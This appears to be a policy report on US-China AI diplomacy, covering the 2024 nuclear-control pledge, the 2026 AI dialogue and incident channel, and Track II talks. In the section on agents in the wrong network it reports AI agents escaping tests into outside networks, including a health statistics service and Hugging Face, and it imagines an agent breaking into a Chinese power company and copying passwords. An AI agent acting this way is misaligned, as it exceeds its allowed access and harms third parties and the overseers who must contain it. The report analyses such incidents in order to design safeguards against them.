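The idea of keeping AI out of the control of nuclear weapons was already public, so the more interesting question is why China agreed to it in November 2024. Four days before the Woodside summit of November 2023, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, reported that the leaders would also pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund as saying that the White House was interested in such limits, and quoted another expert's view that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree." The presidents announced no such pledge.

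In June 2024, a month after leading the American delegation in Geneva, Tarun Chhabra said publicly that China did not accept the American policy on AI and nuclear weapons (The Washington Times, 2024). In September, China declined to endorse the text from the South Korean summit. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan how China's position had changed since then. He said he couldn't speak for Beijing's decision-making. When pressed, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did.

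There are several plausible explanations for China's agreement. Beijing may have objected to the wider American wording and accepted the narrow one because it placed fewer demands on China's warning and communications systems. It may also have found a two-country statement easier to accept than a multilateral text it had not controlled. The Lima meeting was almost certainly the presidents' last while Biden was in office, and both had reason to want a result. The official contacts of 2024 could also have helped. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, writes that the Geneva talks "produced" the agreement, though the rather bad-tempered accounts of that meeting suggest this is too simple. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* stresses months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear talks, and notes that the Biden administration had issued its own rules on AI and national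 security a month before Lima.

Track II dialogue could have helped here in a way the documents wouldn't show. If Chinese experts had accepted the principle by April 2024, American officials who read the Brookings essay would have known that the idea was conceivable in Beijing. That might have encouraged them to keep asking after two refusals. Chinese officials could have heard from their own experts that the Americans weren't setting a trap.

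Participants had ways to pass ideas from the talks to their governments. Besides the summary reports that Xiao and Zhu mention, the Tsinghua center does commissioned research for China's Foreign Ministry, and Shanahan's group planned to see Pentagon officials again after Thailand. But nobody has shown that any particular report or briefing dealt with nuclear weapons or reached the people who drafted the Lima text.

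No official who worked on the statement has publicly confirmed that Track II influenced it. Sullivan did not credit Track II in Lima. Shanahan had retired by 2024 and was not describing his own work in government, as Sarah Beran was when she discussed the military talks.

The evidence that Track II influenced the 2024 statement is therefore moderate, though stronger than for the Geneva agenda because the texts match more closely. The dialogues probably made the principle more familiar to people in both capitals and may have helped Beijing accept it. Shanahan's "only possible" claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the United States had adopted the policy, publicly asked China to do the same, and kept negotiating until it did.

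### What the promise leaves open

Neither president defined human control. The Arms Control Association explains the usual distinction between a human "in the loop," who must approve an action before it happens, and one "on the loop," who can stop it but needn't approve it. The United States says its policy is to keep a human in the loop, but the Lima statement doesn't include that requirement. On a generous reading, the statement might allow a system that would launch unless somebody pressed a key within five minutes, since a human could prevent the launch.

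An order given in advance is an even harder case. Suppose a leader set a machine to retaliate if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the capital. The leader would have made a decision of a kind, perhaps years earlier, but the machine would determine whether the conditions had been met.

Chinese scholars have described the promise more broadly than the text does. In the June 2026 collection from Tsinghua, Sun Chenghao calls it a principle that nuclear weapons are "always under human control," which seems to cover the weapons in their silos as well as the decision to use them. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said that humans should take ultimate responsibility and keep all relevant weapons systems under control. These statements are welcome, but an American planner can't learn from them how much AI China uses for early warning.

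The two governments also did not agree on a way to verify the promise, and it is hard to imagine one that either would accept. Inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of each country's most secret system, and a programmer could change the software after they left. The lack of verification matters less than it might seem to, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war and both therefore have good reasons to keep the promise without inspection. The incentive is weaker for the earlier steps, where each military may believe that faster analysis gives it an advantage.

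The principle survived the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that the United States would keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. But in July the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear states had not agreed on definitions or guidelines and were not discussing how to enforce the principle. Its review predates the November 2026 understanding on military decisions.

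### Extending it to other states and weapons

Sun proposes that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and then promote it jointly at the United Nations. Much of the first task is already done. Britain and France made their commitment with the United States in 2022. Russia told a 2026 nuclear treaty conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India said the same year that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle.

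A joint text would add something if it specified what the promise covers. Russia would be a problem because it opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. The United States and China have also been reluctant to sign wider texts. Both declined to join a more recent summit declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although the Chinese delegate there again called for weapons to remain under human control.

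Sun would also extend the principle to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect. He doesn't name any, but suggests that Track II dialogues work out the definition first. A long-range conventional missile that can destroy nuclear launchers or a cyberattack on a warning satellite might qualify. Both militaries would probably resist a rule that slowed their response to attacks on ships or airfields, where commanders expect to rely on automation.

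Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists an official dialogue with China on military AI first among its next steps. Qi proposes adding mutual pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has always declined to match China's longstanding pledge, so that proposal is unlikely to be adopted.

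Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that both sides should take account of AI's possible benefits. His most useful suggestion is a less ambitious one, that experts divide nuclear systems and crisis scenarios into steps, identify the risk at each step, and then look for red lines that both countries would accept. One such red line might be that no leader should receive an attack warning based on a single AI system unless a human analyst has checked it against a separate sensor.

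## The official AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

After Geneva, the two governments went more than two years without another official meeting on AI. New talks came out of a series of summits between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did much of the negotiating for the United States. By late November, the governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Bessent had described an understanding on military decisions. The governments had published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

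### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

On May 19, after Trump visited Beijing that month, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced one, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but Trump and Bessent had both talked about it on television. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi, but that these were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other." Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models.

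Bessent also presented the talks as something the United States could safely hold because it was ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubts there would be any discussions if China were leading, and wants to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules before taking them to the rest of the world. This is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials who already suspected that American safety proposals were a trap.

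The summer brought more disputes than progress. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Americans accused them of copying US models. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, which led Alibaba to ban internal use of Claude. Xiao described these disputes on September 3 and criticised her own government for not setting out a clear public agenda, which left Washington to shape much of it. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on September 7 about talks in the coming weeks, its spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication, 邵 and 冯 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

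On September 20 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua reported that the two had discussed AI but gave no details. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

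China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That is probably why both governments spoke a few days later of the "next" exchange. Diplomats and national security officials had led the Geneva talks, but the officials who discussed AI incidents in 2026 were also negotiating tariffs.

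The trade talks were in their eighth round and both presidents cared about them, so this arrangement gave AI a place on the agenda of a forum that actually met. But trade negotiators don't necessarily know how an AI agent fails, and a government angry about tariffs could hold up the AI talks as well.

### What the two governments published

Xi was in the United States on a state visit from September 23 to 25. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on the evening of September 25, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on September 26. Each has a three-sentence passage on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*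 (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American claim about terminology in the last row of the table.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
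| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and mentions no such agreement |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, a meaning American officials evidently don't intend. In that sense, an "SI incident" would be much rarer than a chatbot breaking into a server. The two governments were setting up a channel to prevent misunderstandings but could not agree in public on what to call its subject. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent years on this kind of problem.

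Apart from the names, the passages are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Neither government defines an incident, names an agency, or mentions testing, loss of control, export controls or military AI. The Chinese document separately reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," but it doesn't connect this with AI. A naval officer with a malfunctioning drone would therefore not know from the text which line to use.

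An incident channel was about as much as Trump was likely to accept. It requires a government to share information after something goes wrong, but doesn't require any company to slow down or leave out a capability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

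The Chinese Foreign Ministry avoided overstating the importance of the dialogue. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described talks with Washington as part of a stable US-China relationship. China had taken much the same position in Geneva.

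### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue on November 10, at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command." He said they had also agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He warned his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

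These subjects came from the American side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary had not listed them. Shi and Liu's Xinhua report on the dinner, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel. The omission means little, since Xinhua had already reported the channel in September in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

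Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting of about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised both governments in September not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

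The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
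- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, even a single drone's choice of target, while the other two cover only "major" actions. A general who sent out a thousand drones and let them find their own targets would arguably satisfy the last version, because a human had launched the operation. The word "involved" also leaves at least as much open to interpretation as "human control" did in the Lima statement.

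Reuters quotes no Chinese official on this understanding, and its account relies on one American's description in a television interview. By contrast, both governments included the nuclear principle in their written summaries of the 2024 Lima meeting. Xi could well have agreed to something of the kind. China's November 2025 white paper called for humans to keep control of weapons systems, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control. But these general positions don't show that he accepted Bessent's wording or the difference between "any" and "major." The reported understanding is best treated as an American account of what the two leaders agreed.

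It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments had not set a separate date, and no public report of a meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the presidents had little time for AI, because they also had to cover Iran, farm exports and chips in the same hour. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

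### What an incident channel needs

In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. By November he was describing a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Before anyone could use it, officials would have to settle at least when to send a message, who sends and receives it, what it contains, and what the other government does next.

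The threshold for reporting an incident is probably the hardest issue to settle. If the two governments had to report every time a model accessed an outside computer without permission, there could be so many notices that nobody read them. If they had to report only serious damage, the sender would wait until it knew how bad the damage was, and by then the other government might have reached its own conclusions. A rule based on borders would be quicker to apply. Each government would send a notice whenever it learned that an AI system under test or in commercial use in its country had entered a network in the other country, whatever the system did there. This rule wouldn't cover spying, which neither government is going to report.

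The government that would send a warning may not know that an incident has happened. Private companies own frontier AI in the United States, and Bessent said in May that their cooperation with the government had all been voluntary. A company might delay telling Washington about an incident while its lawyers review its liability. Xiao describes a wider "expertise-authority gap," in which companies, universities and safety groups understand frontier systems but only governments can manage a national crisis.

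Open-weight models also complicate the question of who should notify whom. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government would know no more about the attack than the US government does. On a literal reading of Bessent's description, China should send the notice. In practice, American officials would call their Chinese counterparts to ask about it.

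The receiving country needs someone on duty at all hours who can understand a technical message and has the authority to alert others. A trade official in Beijing could do little with a list of internet addresses. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contact points between the relevant agencies and building a more formal crisis mechanism later. Messages would then reach people who understand them, but two agencies could send different accounts of the same accident.

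To decide the content, the two sides could start from the short list in Qi Haotian's proposal for a crisis channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

The reply to an alert matters as much as the alert itself. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice and no shared criteria for sending one. He fears that one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. At a minimum, the receiver should confirm receipt and say when it will answer more fully. Without a reply, the sender would have to guess whether the other government believed its explanation.

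### A model from the talks on safety at sea

The most detailed public design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also published Guest and Williams' brief. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would:

1. develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
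3. set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss unsafe encounters between their ships and aircraft. Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group. Subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would handle the details on both the military and civilian sides, and the governments would build the structure in phases. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones, Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including the maritime meetings and the Defense Telephone Link, a hotline between the two militaries.

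The order of the four functions is sensible, because if officials first agree on what an incident is, the people who write the notification procedure know its purpose. The two governments instead announced the channel before any definitions, so they have no agreed reason to use it. They may have had good political reasons, since a summit needs a result and a list of definitions would have been a less exciting one.

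The maritime precedent is less encouraging than Godek and Elmgren suggest. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. The maritime meetings satisfied all three conditions, yet they stopped with the other military talks in 2022 and did not resume until April 2024. So the format can survive a long interruption, but Beijing was willing to interrupt it over an unrelated dispute just when an accident would have been most dangerous.

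An intrusion by an AI agent also leaves less shared evidence than a near-collision at sea. Two captains who nearly collide both know that it happened, and each has radar records of the other's movements. After an AI agent has been inside a company's network, the laboratory and the victim hold different records, and the victim may not have noticed the intrusion. The fourth function, a joint review afterwards, would therefore be both more useful and harder to arrange. The victim would want to see the agent's full log, which would show how to break into the victim's network.

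### An agent in the wrong network

This kind of accident has already happened, though apparently not between the American and Chinese governments. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Xiao cites another case, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it. A similar intrusion into a Chinese power company would be more serious diplomatically, since Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is a company.

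Suppose a laboratory in California tests an AI agent on a Friday evening by telling it to break into a mock electricity company, but somebody has left the test machine connected to the internet. The agent finds a real company in Guangdong with a similar name, gets in through a flaw in its remote-access software, and copies a file of passwords.

Three hours later, the company's security staff notice the intrusion and tell Beijing. They see a skilled attack on the electricity supply, coming from servers rented in the United States. After another three hours, the laboratory reads its logs and shuts the agent down. In Guangdong the activity stops, which to a suspicious analyst looks like an attacker who has found what he wanted and left, perhaps after hiding something for later.

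With a working channel, the laboratory calls Washington in the seventh hour and an official sends a notice in the ninth. In it, the official lists the agent's entry and exit times, the addresses it used, and the file it copied, and states that the laboratory has stopped it. The Chinese staff can check each of these against their own records. If the notice also leads them to a second entry point they had missed, it is much more believable, since a spy would be reluctant to reveal that.

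It still wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident. An intelligence agency could use a laboratory test as cover, and might sacrifice one operation to protect another. The laboratory could support its story by sharing the test plan with the mock company's name in it, but Beijing would then learn how the laboratory tests its models and what this one can do, the kind of disclosure that worried Guest and Williams. The notice also has to mention the software flaw so that the company can fix it. Other firms around the world, including American ones, may be running the same software, so the sender should warn the software's maker at the same time.

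The two governments might not agree that the case called for a notice. The laboratory stopped the agent as soon as someone checked on it, so the case was a loss of control under the Chinese glossary's definition but not under the American one. A threshold based on crossing a border would avoid this disagreement.

### The unanswered call of 2023

The incident channel can help only if the other side answers. The Chinese military did not answer when US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried the hotline during the 2023 balloon crisis. The cause was most likely political rather than technical, since military talks were already suspended and taking the call would have meant discussing the balloon with Austin.

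The laboratory case is easier in one respect than the 2023 balloon incident, when the United States called and China, which owned the balloon, didn't answer. In the scenario, the country whose AI system has strayed makes the call, and the other side has reasons to want its explanation, from which Beijing could learn, for example, which passwords to change.

The old problem returns if the roles are reversed and Washington calls to ask about a Chinese AI agent found inside an American bank. An honest answer might be an admission, and the Chinese official on duty would probably need senior approval to give it. Bessent's description relies on the agent's owner speaking first, which China did not do with the balloon.

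The two governments can reduce the risk through the channel's design. Austin wanted to talk to a minister, and a minister's decision to take a call is political. A written message to a duty desk needs no such decision. The desk could acknowledge every message automatically and exchange a test message each week, so that operators notice if the line stops working. Routine use for small matters would also help, because if the line is used only for grave news, any message on it may look like a threat. These measures cannot make a government reply in substance, but they would at least ensure that the explanation reaches somebody before the generals meet.

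### Was it a Track II idea?

People in the unofficial dialogues had put most of the channel's elements on record before September 20, when Bessent announced the American proposal.

| Date | Proposal | Difference from the official channel |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Scientists in Venice: national authorities that agree on incident reporting | Meant for many states |
| After July 2025 | Colin Kahl: settle how to communicate when a military AI system does something unintended | Military only |
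| Early 2026 | Kyle Chan: an emergency line for cyberattacks that appear to come from the other country | Concerns attackers, not accidents |
| April 2026 | Scientists in London: shared warnings about AI-enabled cyber threats | Concerns threats, not accidents |
| June 2026 | Qi Haotian: a crisis channel to establish whether an anomaly is real | More detailed; published after the Beijing summit |
| September 3, 2026 | Xiao: contact points and communication on major incidents | Begins with agencies instead of a single channel |

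Xiao's article comes closest, and it appeared 17 days before the American proposal. She wrote it in a personal capacity, but she takes part in both the Brookings talks and the digital economy dialogue. The idea of a channel was therefore on record before the official proposal. But the official version has little detail. It contains no unusual definition or message format to match to a particular text, and anyone who had heard of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow could have thought of it.

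Given the dates, the idea could also have passed from officials to Xiao. The governments had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and by September 7 reporters were asking about imminent talks. Xiao, whose centre does research for the Foreign Ministry, may have known roughly what officials were considering, or may have been preparing readers for it.

Ideas could have reached the negotiators by several routes, though nobody has documented one. The digital economy delegates send their recommendations to both governments, and in October 2025 they asked for talks on AI safety focused on compatible testing methods, which is close to what Bessent promised in November 2026. He made the promise at a dinner of the organisation that runs that dialogue, but this doesn't show that he had listened to the delegates a year earlier. The former officials in the Brookings talks had mostly worked at the Pentagon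 and the White House, so any contacts they had at the Treasury are less obvious.

The case for Track II looks stronger on the Chinese side. As of September 20, Beijing had not publicly accepted the American proposal, but it agreed within a week. By then, Chinese experts had discussed accidents with Americans for years, and Qi and Xiao had both argued in print for something similar, so the proposal can't have surprised the people who advise the Foreign Ministry. But officials had also had four months since the Beijing summit to do the preparatory work themselves.

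No official quoted on the channel credits an unofficial (Track II) dialogue with creating it. In EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent says that Trump directed the official dialogue. A treasury secretary would say that whether or not Track II contributed, so his statement is weak evidence that it didn't.

### The rival explanation

In May, Bessent gave a reason for American interest in the subject. He told CNBC that Claude Mythos had brought a sudden jump in capability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, then discussed the coming talks with China. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. This also helps explain why a treasury secretary was negotiating about AI, since a model that can break into banks is a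 financial risk. The Treasury could recognize that risk without a think tank pointing it out.

The accidents were a second reason. Before 2026, an official who proposed a channel for AI incidents would have had to describe hypothetical ones. By September there had been several real ones, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. Bessent asked for notification of incidents, which is what a government would want after several of them.

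The timing also favours this explanation. The scientists in Venice had called for incident reporting two years earlier and Kahl had made his suggestion the previous year, but neither government acted on either proposal. The two presidents agreed to talk within weeks of learning about Mythos and announced a channel four months later. Other things had changed as well. The trade truce gave the two governments a reason to keep meeting, and with four summits planned for the year, they needed results that required few concessions.

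The new capabilities and the accidents are enough to explain why the governments acted in 2026, but they explain less well why the result was a two-country channel and not, say, another round of sanctions. The dialogues may have contributed to that choice by making the idea of a channel familiar in both capitals and by showing each side that the other's experts took accidents seriously. The evidence for this modest role is weaker than the evidence that the dialogues influenced the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, where the Brookings text and the official one at least resemble each other closely. The case for it would be stronger if the governments published rules for the channel that used the categories from the glossaries or Qi's list of what a message should contain.

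## How former negotiators, participants and critics judge the dialogues

A small poll in Kimmel's September 2026 essay offers the most direct comparison of what negotiators and Track II participants expect from AI talks. Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue from 1 to 5 for both feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that the two governments would make meaningful progress, given all the ways their talks can fail, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

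The former officials and the Track II group both thought the topics were valuable, but they disagreed about feasibility. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, on which the two presidents had already reached an agreement in 2024, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

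Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Kimmel recommends starting with the weapons risks, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align. But the former negotiators gave those topics no better than an even chance of success. The weapons risks must therefore rank high because of their value scores, the Track II group's optimism, or both.

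### What thirteen people can show

Kimmel, a former diplomat, found the former officials through his own professional connections, and the Track II group through connections and referrals. His friends and colleagues may well share his outlook, so we can't infer from the results what former negotiators in general think. A margin of error would be meaningless because it assumes a random sample.

The ranking of individual topics is also fragile. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5, so a 3 presumably means even odds. If six of the seven officials gave a topic 3 and the last gave it 4, the average would be 3.14, just above even odds. If the last official gave it 2 instead, the average would be 2.86, and the topic would look unlikely to succeed.

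The gap between the groups is somewhat more reliable because it appeared on nearly every topic, but two or three enthusiasts among the six could have raised the scores across topics. The cause of the gap is also unclear. The former officials may be right because they have seen how such talks fail, or they may wrongly expect AI talks to go as those on trade and cybersecurity did. The Track II participants may know something about Chinese experts' willingness to cooperate, or they may need to believe in work that takes up their time.

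The poll was also about official talks, not the usefulness of Track II. Someone could give an official dialogue poor odds and still think the unofficial ones were worth holding, perhaps for that reason.

Kimmel gives some grounds for the officials' caution. China pulled back from dialogue after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese jet collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement didn't last.

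### A nuclear dialogue that ran for 15 years

Most objections to the AI dialogues predate them and can be checked against a finished series of dialogues on nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts met 22 times from 2004 to 2019, split evenly between Beijing and Hawaii. Serving officials and officers attended in a private capacity, which made the series Track 1.5. Roberts (2020) puts the Pentagon's spending on the series at about $5 million in *Taking Stock*, a volume he edited that includes a Chinese assessment by Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general.

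Washington wanted to use the nuclear dialogues to learn how China thought about nuclear weapons and to prepare the way for official talks. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, judge that the series achieved the first aim but not the second. The Americans shared more information than they received, but most of what they shared was already public. China published so little that even modest disclosures were valuable. Yao recalls that Hu Side, whom she calls China's top nuclear scientist, gave a comprehensive briefing on the modernisation of the country's arsenal.

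Santoro and Gromoll took part in many rounds, Santoro helped organise them, and the Pentagon agency that had funded the dialogue also sponsored their review. These ties are a reason to give somewhat less weight to their favourable verdict on the information gained. Their admission that the series never led to official talks is more credible, because they had good reason to want the opposite.

### Talks that change nothing

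Kimmel writes that some in Washington argue Beijing gains from long talks because they postpone changes it doesn't want. The unofficial nuclear dialogue supports this objection. Santoro and Gromoll report that Chinese participants kept saying official talks would begin "when the conditions are ripe," but never explained what those conditions were. After repeated American requests, the Chinese began to argue that the unofficial series was going so well that official talks were unnecessary. The Americans warned that this reasoning could end the series. They suspended it in 2019, after China had failed to host two successive Beijing rounds and had started sending more junior people.

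Yao gives more weight to the collapse in relations. In Roberts' volume, she writes that China postponed the 2018 round because the United States had sanctioned a Chinese military department and the department's head. Chinese participants also had trouble getting visas, and several reported harassment at American airports. These explanations can both be true. Beijing had resisted official talks even when relations were good, but the later disputes probably explain why it let the unofficial talks decline too.

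Stalling harms the other side only if that side holds back while it waits. The United States did not change its nuclear posture towards China to obtain official talks, so it is hard to see what it lost from the delay beyond money and time. The AI dialogues haven't held Washington back either, since it has kept tightening its chip controls during them. They also haven't replaced official talks, which the two governments held in 2024 and agreed to resume in 2026.

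Kimmel accepts that China may want to talk without acting, but says the same could be true of the United States. Either government might want another item for a summit announcement or a reputation for responsibility. He sees this as a reason to choose narrow subjects on which both countries face the same danger, rather than to give up on talks.

### Shared words and guarded speakers

Two governments can also agree on words that they understand differently, and so might commit themselves to different things. Kimmel notes that Xi's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI could have meant AI that protects its users or AI that protects China's own technology from foreign threats.

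The usual reply is that Track II exists partly to find these differences, as Brookings and Tsinghua did with their glossaries. The nuclear talks show that this can work, but slowly. To Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they looked alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. They took "strategic stability" to cover the whole balance of power between the countries, and wondered whether the Americans wanted to preserve it by stopping China's rise. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the two sides needed four to five years to reach a common understanding of such basic concepts.

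Americans normally take nuclear "parity" to mean having similar numbers of weapons. Roberts reports that the Chinese military's dictionary defines it as a condition in which each side is vulnerable to the other, which a much smaller arsenal might achieve. An American who asked whether China wanted parity could therefore get an honest answer about mutual vulnerability and mistake it for an answer about numbers of weapons.

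Spending four or five years defining terms was tolerable for nuclear weapons, which changed slowly. In AI, engineers might stop using a term before the experts finish defining it. The existing glossaries give new participants a head start, but the experts would have to keep updating them.

One objection is that Chinese participants can't speak freely, so Americans learn only the official line. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expected this problem in AI talks because of the Chinese participants' closer ties to their government.

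In the nuclear talks, Chinese participants arrived with stilted prepared statements. After three to five years of meeting largely the same people, they became more willing to say which subjects Beijing was reviewing or debating. From the late 2000s, members of the Chinese delegation regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force were absent at first, then sat silently along the back wall, and eventually presented papers at the table, but none attended in 2019.

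People evidently spoke more openly after they had known each other for a long time, but political trouble could make them less open again. Santoro and Gromoll also found small groups and role-playing games especially useful for getting Chinese participants to talk. Samm Sacks has likewise found people more candid in private AI talks, though outsiders can't check how candid they were.

### Who attends, and what they might give away

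The Americans who attend AI dialogues mostly chose to be there, so they may be more inclined to cooperate than the officials they hope to persuade. Kimmel's poll is consistent with this. The nuclear talks suggest the same could be true of the Chinese. By the mid-2010s, several Chinese participants openly supported official talks, but one complained that Beijing "was not listening to us." If both delegations are friendlier to cooperation than their governments, they can sincerely agree on something that neither government will accept.

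Guest and colleagues suggest inviting some people with hawkish views of the other country and some with dovish views, all of whom should be willing to engage constructively. Organisers may find these aims hard to combine. A group without hawks would learn little about what Washington might reject, but a hawk who mainly wants to argue would spoil the discussion.

Some people who distrust Beijing still support talks. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. At the October 2026 Brookings event that China Daily covered, he said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls but doesn't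 think they rule out cooperation on AI safety.

The critics come from both parties. After the May summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that an AI dialogue with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the administration's plan for official talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the plan but wanted details.

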